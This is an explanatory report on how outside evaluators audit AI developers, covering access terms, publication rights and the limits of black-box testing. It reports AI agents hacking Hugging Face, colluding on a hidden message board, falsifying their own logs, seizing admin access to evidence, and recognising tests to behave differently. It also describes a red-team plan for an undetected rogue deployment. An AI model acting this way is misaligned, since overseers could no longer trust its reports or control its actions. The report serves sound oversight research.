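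Extensive access and strong powers have not always been enough. The OCC had about 65 examiners on site at JPMorgan Chase in 2012, when the bank's London traders lost more than $6 billion. A Senate inquiry found that the bank had left the traders' growing portfolio out of reports it sent to the OCC, and that examiners had failed to follow up on warning signs. The inquiry also found that the bank had once briefly stopped sending examiners a daily profit report because it worried about leaks.

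The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's March 2023 collapse found that supervisors had identified serious problems but had not acted forcefully enough to get the bank to fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers.

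## How much access did AI evaluators have before October 2026?

Outsiders who tested AI models before October 2026 had almost none of a bank examiner's powers. In every well-documented case, a developer invited them and set the terms. Their access still grew, from questioning unfinished models in 2023 to reading a company's internal code in 2026.

### Testing models before release

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model (train it a little further to bring out particular skills). It also had no access to the version OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and solve problems better. OpenAI acknowledged in its documentation that reliably judging the released model's dangerous abilities would require the team to test that version and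 do its own fine-tuning. According to METR, there was no formal expectation that its results would affect the release, and no developer had yet formally committed to giving it access.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memorandums of understanding that gave the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, access to major new models before and after release, as FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported. The announcement did not specify how long before release the access would begin. That December, the institute and its British counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 and published the results in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. They called the findings preliminary because they had limited time and resources.

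The agreements continued under the Trump administration, which renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. That September, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) described the company's ongoing work with CAISI. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and found two security flaws, which OpenAI said it fixed within one business day.

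The British institute got more access. From May 2025 it worked with unreleased versions of OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, models that lacked some of the usual guardrails, and the written reasoning of the models that monitor users. OpenAI also switched off some protections so the testers could probe the others separately. This is OpenAI's account of its own openness, but it also says the testers produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. OpenAI called the agreements voluntary, so it could presumably have ended them.

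Time was often the tighter limit. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its latest models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient. METR wrote that month that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with simple tools, and that more effort would probably have drawn better performance from the model. For GPT-5 that August, METR received more background information and some of the model's unedited reasoning. In return, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication.

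### Reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports

Tests run shortly before release miss whatever a model does inside the company until then. In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on the risks of both internal and public use of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models. It argued that they carried a very low risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic then asked METR to check the argument.

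METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists what Anthropic showed METR. It read the full, unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. METR could also ask for more information. It asked how Anthropic checked the accuracy of its monitors, how far training might have pushed the model to disguise its reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. It also asked about a deceptive persona that had appeared in early snapshots of the model. Anthropic answered partly in writing and partly in calls.

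Anthropic also filled in a checklist of assumptions that METR expected its judgement to depend on. METR published the questions but could not publish Anthropic's answers.

The list of evidence does not include any search by METR of Anthropic's files or systems, so METR had to trust what the company told it on several points. Direct questions still make it harder to hide a problem, because a company has to refuse to answer or lie instead of just keeping quiet.

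The exchange changed both documents. An earlier version of METR's review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version raises three significant and nine minor ones. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but its main remaining doubt was that Opus 4 could be doing a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, which the tests in the report might not reveal. METR considered this unlikely.

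Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions. METR compared the redacted and unredacted versions and judged that the cuts were small and marked in place, and that Anthropic's reasons for them (commercial secrets and the risk of misuse) were fair. Only two redacted items mattered to METR's conclusions: an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4 compared with its predecessor, and how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. After METR asked for a summary, Anthropic added a note that it had shared this information with METR. Readers can't check either item, but they know that METR saw and relied on both.

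According to METR's list of its publications, it reviewed two more Anthropic risk reports in March and May 2026, and parts of another that autumn. Anthropic therefore kept inviting a reviewer that had publicly criticised it. But METR's 2025 review had endorsed the company's main conclusion, so this is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a reviewer who rejected that conclusion.

### Three weeks inside a company

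In March 2026 METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one staff member attacked part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, he had to imagine he was an evil Claude and work out how to launch a rogue deployment without getting caught. A rogue deployment is a group of AI agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

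METR used the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which also drew on models and information from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment. METR published this finding even though the participants presumably did not welcome it.

OpenAI held a similar exercise from 21 July to 11 August 2026. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), Rein of METR and Kaufman of Redwood Research report that they could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation, as well as the instructions and settings of its agent monitoring system, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They investigated how much of the agents' work the system covered and whether agents could disable or evade it, and found several new weaknesses.

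OpenAI protected its secrets with a form of managed access. According to CNA, OpenAI staff accompanied both researchers on site, and the researchers worked on company devices that never left the building. AI companies worry that embedded evaluators could carry confidential information to rivals. They also have some reason to worry that others could steal it from the evaluators. In August 2026 METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and probed its systems, though METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

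The publication terms were more restrictive than in METR's review for Anthropic. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what it had removed. Rein and Kaufman saw far more of OpenAI's systems than METR had seen of Anthropic's in 2025, but readers of the summary are less able to judge whether anything important is missing. The evaluators expected more transparency in future exercises.

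They also could not establish whether the system is safe now. They examined it as it stood on 21 July, while OpenAI was already changing it, and the summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after they finished. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### Six days on the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. According to The Decoder, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI discovered that its own models were responsible. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved.

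The two sides agreed terms on 29 July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists seven questions. Six resemble those METR had published the day before, on matters such as the agents' reasoning and whether they colluded. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the design of ExploitGym contributed.

The agreement left out other questions from METR's list, such as whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had begun in May, and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could therefore describe the attack in detail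 but could not explain where the behaviour came from, which OpenAI would need to know to prevent it.

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, worked for METR under contract. They took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of its models for free. They originally planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice, bringing the total to six days.

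They mainly used a copy of the agents' message board and transcripts of individual agents, and they also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and private written reasoning. The table shows how the transcripts accumulated.

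| Visit | Transcripts | Share of the relevant activity they covered |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Unknown |
| 5–6 August | The same 285 or so | Roughly 30%, by OpenAI's later estimate |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | A little over 90% |

OpenAI had picked the early transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much the selection missed, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. Of the 15 that concerned the attack, it could trace only three (OpenAI later traced six). The team repeated the test with the larger set in mid-August and traced 99 of 100 messages. It could check the transcripts without trusting OpenAI's selection because it had the whole message board to compare them against.

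The extra transcripts changed the findings. The investigators didn't learn until their third visit that agents had faked entries in their own records, so that some transcripts showed commands and results that didn't match what had happened. They found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all of them small trials. They also learned on that visit that "PHASEONE", which they had thought was a stage in one of the agents' projects, was an agent's name. The agent that usually used the name had given hundreds of assignments to others.

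OpenAI had no stated obligation to extend the visit. If the visit had lasted only two days, the team would have had to report on about 285 transcripts of unknown coverage and a full copy of the message board that arrived late on the final day. A right to see every file would have done little to solve this problem. After leaving the building, the investigators could no longer consult the data, and in one case they could not confirm whether an agent had carried out an experiment that the report describes.

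### Who read the transcripts

Three people could not have read the evidence in six days. Many transcripts were several million tokens long. Tokens are the chunks of text that a language model processes, each about three quarters of an English word. Even if the transcripts averaged one million tokens, all 1,300 would hold almost a billion words. A person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them.

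The team therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand. Greenblatt later said the output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", Mother Jones reported. One agent left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third, describing how an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent label, did not make clear that this was deceptive.

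Wijk and colleagues used analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of the same model. They saw no sign that it lied to them in its analysis, but they weren't confident that they would have detected it. An independent model might have reduced this risk, but using one would have meant either showing OpenAI's secrets to another company or running a rival's model on OpenAI's premises.

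The investigators also needed OpenAI's help to work quickly. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking interfered with their analysis until it supplied a version without them. It also raised the limit on how much text they could process from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 180 million on the second and 400 million on the third. OpenAI was generous here, but it could have greatly slowed the work without refusing to share any documents.

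More investigators would have helped with the checking, but people with the right skills are scarce, and each new one has to learn the company's systems. Money was probably not the obstacle, since METR had announced commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months. A longer stay might have helped as much as a bigger team, because the investigators were still correcting basic misunderstandings on their fifth and sixth days.

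### What the investigators could not check or print

The main model behind the attack was an unreleased research system that OpenAI deactivated and encrypted after the incident. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not question the model or rerun the situation with small changes to see what triggered the attack. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use the model either. The investigators also had no direct access to OpenAI's systems and had to ask staff for each set of data.

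Some of the evidence may have been damaged before anyone copied it. By 19 July, agents had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had changed the board in any important way, but they could not rule it out because the transcripts from the last days before the copy were outside the investigation's scope. The gap resembles a break in a weapons inspector's continuity of knowledge, except that the agents under investigation may have caused it.

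OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. The public report paraphrases some of the others and marks the paraphrases. OpenAI also cut details of the main model's training and the length of the transcripts. The report opens by stating that OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the text notes it. The monitoring pilot overlapped with this investigation and involved the same company and the same two evaluator organisations, but its report could not describe redactions in the same way.

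Drafting took up much of the time. The team sent OpenAI six versions between 1 and 21 August, and OpenAI returned comments, redactions or both. The team says it stands by its conclusions. It also admits that it worried about discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident, and that this worry influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions.

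### Refusals and delays on record

Few cases of refused access are public. At a British summit in November 2023, companies promised to let governments test models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that Britain's AI Safety Institute was still waiting for this access from most of the leading developers. METR also did not have access to the final GPT-4, though OpenAI disclosed this and there is no sign that METR demanded the model and was refused. Cases of a developer ending an evaluator's access partway through an evaluation are even harder to find.

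The best-documented delay comes from the Hugging Face investigation. On 3 August the team asked OpenAI for broader data, but offered to proceed without it if the report could state what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying that the full set would take substantial extra time to assemble. Nine days later, after OpenAI's own analysis had confirmed how little the transcripts covered, it invited the team back to see a much larger set. The investigators' willingness to declare a scope limitation may have helped, since without the added access OpenAI would have faced a report that openly rested on a minority of the evidence.

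On this record, access that depended on developers' consent mostly widened. But refusals usually happen in private, and even an evaluator free to mention one may keep quiet because it needs the next invitation. Nobody publishes a count of requests, so the few known refusals could mean that developers agree to nearly everything or that evaluators ask for very little.

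## What do the agreements of October and November 2026 guarantee?

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in an essay that AI developers bring outside evaluators into their laboratories, and Anthropic said it would do so. On 12 September Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged that his company would do the same, offering what he called "employee-like access". According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the commitment covered training, evaluation and deployment.

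An evaluator can tell from the phrase only roughly how much it will see, because companies often keep sensitive projects from most of their own staff, and someone has to decide which employee's access the evaluator's will match. The phrase also doesn't fix how long the access lasts. A company can lock employees out on the day it dismisses them, so an evaluator could have exactly what Altman promised and still have only a permission that the company can withdraw.

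The companies then had to turn the promise into terms, and much of the bargaining was about publication. In mid-October, the week Anthropic announced its agreement with METR, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared that findings would leak trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a later Reuters story, cites two unnamed people. One said Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. The other said the sticking point was that information a company regards as crucial intellectual property may also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risks. Neither account can be verified, though the terms Anthropic announced fit the first.

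### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. Those teams' work requires them to look across the company, so the METR employees probably have broader access than an ordinary engineer.

METR has no access to three kinds of material, including customer data and legally privileged information. Customer data seldom bears on whether a model is dangerous, although it could show how people misuse one. British company auditors can't demand privileged information either, but a company may be able to bring much of an incident review under privilege by asking its lawyers to run it.

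The last is model architecture, meaning the design of the network whose parameters training then sets. This could matter a good deal. If a new design let a model carry more of its reasoning from step to step without writing it down, monitors that read the written reasoning would catch less, and METR would have to work out why from the model's behaviour. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes a narrower limit. It mentions only "certain" details of architecture, and it presents the three categories as grounds for redaction, not for denying access. If CNA's version is accurate, METR's position is stronger, because an auditor can take into account a fact it has seen even if it can't publish it.

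Anthropic's staff can speak fairly openly with METR. UA.News reported that Anthropic encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment (whether a model's aims match its developer's). According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, employees may share almost everything outside the closed categories.

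METR doesn't need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrowly defined categories, and METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. METR commented on redactions in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report at Anthropic's request, whereas the agreement now provides for such comments.

On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much Anthropic's use of AI speeds up its own model development. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the assessment had raised concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself, and that some people in the field were calling for new regulation. Anthropic may not have welcomed that reaction, so the publication is modest evidence that the agreement protects findings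 that are awkward for the company. The evidence is only modest because NPR did not say whether METR had used its new access for the assessment.

Six people may also be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that reading Anthropic's internal documents would use up most of the team's capacity, and that Anthropic's own comparison with bank examiners counts against it. Security vendors have an interest in more auditing, but his point has some support, since the American bank regulator had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. JPMorgan had many times more employees than Anthropic, so the gap is smaller than it looks.

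The Reuters story in NDTV omits how long the arrangement lasts and how either side can end it. METR has an access right if Anthropic has promised a year, but if Anthropic can close METR's accounts on a week's notice, METR could lose its wide access as soon as it finds something serious. The public terms are equally consistent with both.

### Anthropic's lower tiers and Accenture

METR is in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information than METR but can publish on similar terms, since they need no approval and may challenge redactions. SecureBio, in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, having already published a pilot review of the previous report.

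A company has sensible reasons to start an evaluator on a small task and to be careful about publication when a chapter covers biological weapons. But Anthropic also said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review, so it will read SecureBio's findings before deciding how far to trust SecureBio. Even if everyone acts in good faith, an evaluator that hopes for more access has a reason to choose its words carefully.

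Accenture's commercial ties to Anthropic raise a different problem. Anthropic named the consulting company as its first embedded evaluator, with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, leading the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic will pay for this work directly, whereas the nonprofits with which it has discussed pilots would use their own money. Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

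Punto Informatico reports that Anthropic's evaluators must be independent of the company, which rules out holding its shares or taking its funding. Accenture seems unable to meet that condition, unless Anthropic applies it only to some evaluators. Accenture's fee may be the lesser worry, since companies also pay for their financial audits. It could lose much more if a damaging report hurt its joint business with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

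### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. It promised them "access to some of the same internal resources our researchers use", quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and listed checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, common protocols also cover matters such as dispute resolution, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication, and each organisation has its own terms within them.

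**Apollo** sent six people for four months to test four claims about subversion, which here means a model working covertly against its developer's intentions. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI has offered Apollo substantial evidence. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* lists code, datasets and the results of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a program scores a model's attempts and rewards the good ones. Apollo can also query checkpoints, and OpenAI has promised records of its training interventions. Apollo had asked for most of this when it argued for examining whole training runs.

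Apollo may use this access only for the agreed claims, on specific models and for set periods. These limits matter most for the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, which a single attempt would refute. Suppose a model made one attempt during a year, and Apollo could read the logs for only two months of that year. The chance that those logs covered the attempt would be one in six. If they didn't, Apollo could honestly support the claim for the period it examined, but a careless reader could take that as support for the whole year.

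OpenAI may also withhold information on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. That promise is useful, but Apollo will find it hard to check, because a file can be both sensitive and unfavourable, and only OpenAI knows why it withheld the file.

Apollo can speak to employees whom OpenAI has approved, and may suggest names. If an unapproved employee approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR. An engineer worried about safety might accept that, but one who thinks a manager hid something probably would not.

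Under the attestation rule, Apollo can publish what employees say only if it has proof or OpenAI formally confirms it. For example, an engineer might mention that a monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's logs, it can report it. If it can't find the logs, it asks OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

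There is a reasonable case for the rule. Engineers misremember things and repeat rumours. Unlike an anonymous remark, a formal statement commits the company, so OpenAI could not later blame a confused employee if the statement was false. But the rule gives OpenAI advance notice of what its staff have told Apollo, and with a short list of approved employees it could often guess who had spoken. It also isn't clear how much Apollo may reveal about a refused attestation. "OpenAI declined to attest to a statement about monitoring" would tell readers very little, while a precise description would come close to publishing the statement itself.

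Apollo Research will publish two reports, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining claims. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, and Apollo may explain what effect the redactions have. OpenAI also agreed that Apollo could describe the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo called an essential part of the pilot.

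**METR** has a different task at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. OpenAI chose the run, but METR would set its own priorities within it and draw its own samples of checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and the monitoring records. An auditor that draws its own sample can estimate how much it has missed, so this is a clear improvement on the early days of the Hugging Face investigation, when OpenAI picked the transcripts by searching for signs of the attack.

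OpenAI's wording is cautious, though: it wrote that it intends to conduct two assessments with METR, and that they had "preliminarily agreed" on one of them, a new test of OpenAI's monitoring system. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that an outside team would ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee who studies similar questions.

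**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, published the most useful detail about its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It has six weeks from early December to review the tests that OpenAI uses to check whether its models deceive, manipulate or cheat. It can use a handful of models, at least one of them internal, read their unedited reasoning, and run some of its own tools and tests on them. It can also see selected internal tests, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the safety case documents, which set out the company's argument that a system is safe enough.

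Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. It takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. OpenAI had to approve the staff Transluce sent, and could screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

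Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That is a serious restriction, because the main model behind the Hugging Face attack was an unreleased research system. If Transluce found that a similar model deceives its overseers, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take a dispute to the committee if OpenAI's managers don't resolve it. Transluce describes the committee as independent, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so outsiders have to trust it to act.

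**Goodfire** studies the internal workings of AI models. It will use its software to monitor training runs and find the causes of bad behaviour, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish findings as it works. thezvi thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had declined. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it resembles an audit less than the other three do.

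### The terms side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the Reuters story on METR's agreement, or Transluce's own announcement, does not give the term.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Internal systems, roughly as risk assessment teams see them, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Code, datasets, training results and checkpoints, for agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected internal tests, many transcripts, safety case documents |
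| Staff contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Employees OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| Duration | Not stated | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | No veto | Own conclusions, but staff remarks only with attestation or independent proof | Editorial control, but no results on internal-only models |
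| Redaction | Narrow categories; METR may dispute cuts publicly | Confidential information, including evidence; Apollo may explain the effect | Intellectual property and other non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions |
| Who can narrow or end it | Not stated | OpenAI may withhold on technical, security or intellectual-property grounds | OpenAI decides on extra access; early ending not stated |

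The terms for Apollo and Transluce are narrower than METR's at Anthropic on staff contact and redaction. Access to evidence is harder to compare, because Reuters described METR's by the systems it can use and OpenAI described Apollo's by the records it will get. These accounts don't show which team would learn more about a particular training run.

### Do the terms meet the pledge?

Transluce wrote that its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She said none of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She argued that employees help an outside researcher find blind spots.

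Slack is a good test of whether access is "employee-like". An employee can search old conversations and discover that a team argued about a test result in June, without knowing beforehand that the argument happened. An assessor who may read only listed documents and meet only listed people has to guess what to ask for. Slack messages also contain personal remarks and business plans unrelated to safety, so a company could reasonably hesitate to share them. It could address that concern by giving assessors access only to the relevant teams' channels.

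Mother Jones also objected that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, and the article is hostile in tone, but the terms it cites are in the companies' own announcements. Terms can reasonably differ, because a team that studies one training run needs different records from a team that studies tests. But the differences make it hard to tell when OpenAI has given one assessor worse terms than another.

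OpenAI told NPR that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships over time, and that it will share what it learns. It added that assessors may ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, wrote that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

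The reply is partly right. Anthropic also says the standards are unsettled, and a company letting outsiders into its systems for the first time has reason to begin with a pilot. The theft of METR's access key in August also showed that leaks are a real risk. But Altman's pledge used his own employees' access as the measure, not an industry standard, and OpenAI already knows what they can see. Evaluators including METR and Apollo had also published proposed minimum terms by mid-October, and Anthropic had announced its agreement with METR a month before OpenAI announced its own.

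OpenAI presented the assessments as part of its commitments under the White House accord it signed in September, and according to thezvi it did not mention Altman's pledge. By OpenAI's description, the accord commits it to independent assessments of its safety controls. That requires much less than employee-like access, and the November agreements may well satisfy it. Google, Meta and xAI signed the same accord, so if OpenAI's description is accurate, their signatures do not commit them to giving anyone the access METR has at Anthropic.

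The promise to deepen access is more specific in one case. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment and broader access, but they have not settled the details.

### Which terms are rights?

The evaluators' strongest rights, meaning those the company can't revoke at will, concern what they may publish. METR can publish on Anthropic without approval, Apollo can describe the limits of its work, and Transluce can list the requests that OpenAI turned down. These rights should remain mostly useful if the company ends access early. If OpenAI shut Transluce out in the third week, Transluce could presumably say so and disclose what it had asked for just before.

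The right to see evidence is weaker. OpenAI has promised Apollo and Transluce certain kinds of records for a fixed time, so refusing them everything would plainly break its word. But words such as "selected" and "handful" leave much of the choice to OpenAI, and Apollo's terms also include the three grounds for withholding. OpenAI could therefore refuse a good deal without anyone being able to prove a breach. METR has wide access at Anthropic, but no publicly known term would stop the company from ending it.

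Auditors need the company's permission for anything beyond the original scope. Transluce says this openly, and the limits on claims, models and periods imply the same for Apollo. Contact with staff also requires permission at OpenAI, because the company controls the list. At Anthropic it depends on encouragement, which managers could withdraw in an email. OpenAI can decline to provide an attestation, but Apollo has the right to report that it declined. METR hardly had even a permission when OpenAI announced its work there, because the company described the assessments as something it intended to do.

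These terms help explain the December argument over whether OpenAI had cut Apollo's assessment to part of one model's training. In November, OpenAI had listed the access it would give in the first of two stages, including "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints". The wording suggests more than one model, but it does not specify how many or who selects them. Mark Chen of OpenAI could therefore call the access an initial step while Alex Meinke of Apollo called it a cut.

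Chen also said that Apollo could ask for more. Transluce can too, and its six weeks should end around mid-January 2027. It has committed to publishing its requests and OpenAI's answers, so its report should give outsiders a rare record of how OpenAI responds to an auditor.

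## Can auditors reach sound findings without the company's agreement?

OpenAI can turn down Transluce's requests for more records, but Transluce can still buy a ChatGPT subscription and test the public model. Auditors can also study models that anyone can download, documents that employees leak, and the server logs of organisations that an AI agent has attacked. If such evidence settled the important questions, auditors would hardly need access rights.

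### Testing the public product

Cen and Alur (2024) make the best case for black-box testing in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, where they argue that it is the minimum access an auditor should have. The auditor knows that the answers came from the system itself, and the company doesn't have to reveal its code or data. The same test works on different companies' models, keeps working after a company changes its training methods, and costs little to repeat. Cen and Alur concede that these tests cannot establish what a developer intended or whether it followed good practice.

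Casper and colleagues had made a detailed case against relying on such tests earlier that year. A tester can prove a fault exists by finding one input that triggers it, but can't prove its absence with any finite number of good answers. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 1,000 conversations of a certain kind. A tester who holds 3,000 of them has a 95% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰), so 3,000 clean results are decent evidence that the rate is lower. But if the public holds 50 million such conversations a day, a rate of one in 100,000 still means 500 dangerous ones daily, and the tester would need about 300,000 conversations to rule out that rate with the same confidence.

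Outsiders also can't test the parts of a product separately. A chatbot usually combines a model with filters that block some questions and answers. When it refuses to explain how to make a poison, an outsider may not know whether the model declined or a filter blocked the exchange. If it was a filter, the model may be dangerous when a thief or the company's staff use it without the filter. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, since Casper and colleagues note that models' explanations tend not to match their actual reasoning.

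### Tests that the model recognises

The calculation above assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Newer research has made that harder to assume. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors at Britain's AI Security Institute, gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them which was which. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, which means it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than the same company's older models in the study.

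The team asked the models directly, so it measured whether they can tell if a transcript comes from real use, not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. The scores also depend on which transcripts are included. Every judge rated transcripts written by one Claude model as the most like real use, and the team had to correct for such differences.

There are signs that some models notice unprompted that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which shows that the rate at which the model remarked on being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra began to recognise when testers were watching it and changed its explanations accordingly.

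Suppose the model in the example recognises 80% of the 3,000 test conversations as tests and behaves well in those. Only the other 600 can then reveal the fault, so the chance of catching it falls from 95% to 45%. If none of them does, an outside tester who doesn't know the model recognised the tests would still report 3,000 clean results.

An auditor with white-box access has some ways to deal with a model recognising that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier trained on internal activations could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied. Other researchers have altered the activations linked to this recognition and found that the model's behaviour changed, so an auditor could in principle suppress the recognition and run the test again. An auditor with an ordinary account can only make the tests more realistic,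 and can't check the activations to see whether the model still recognises them.

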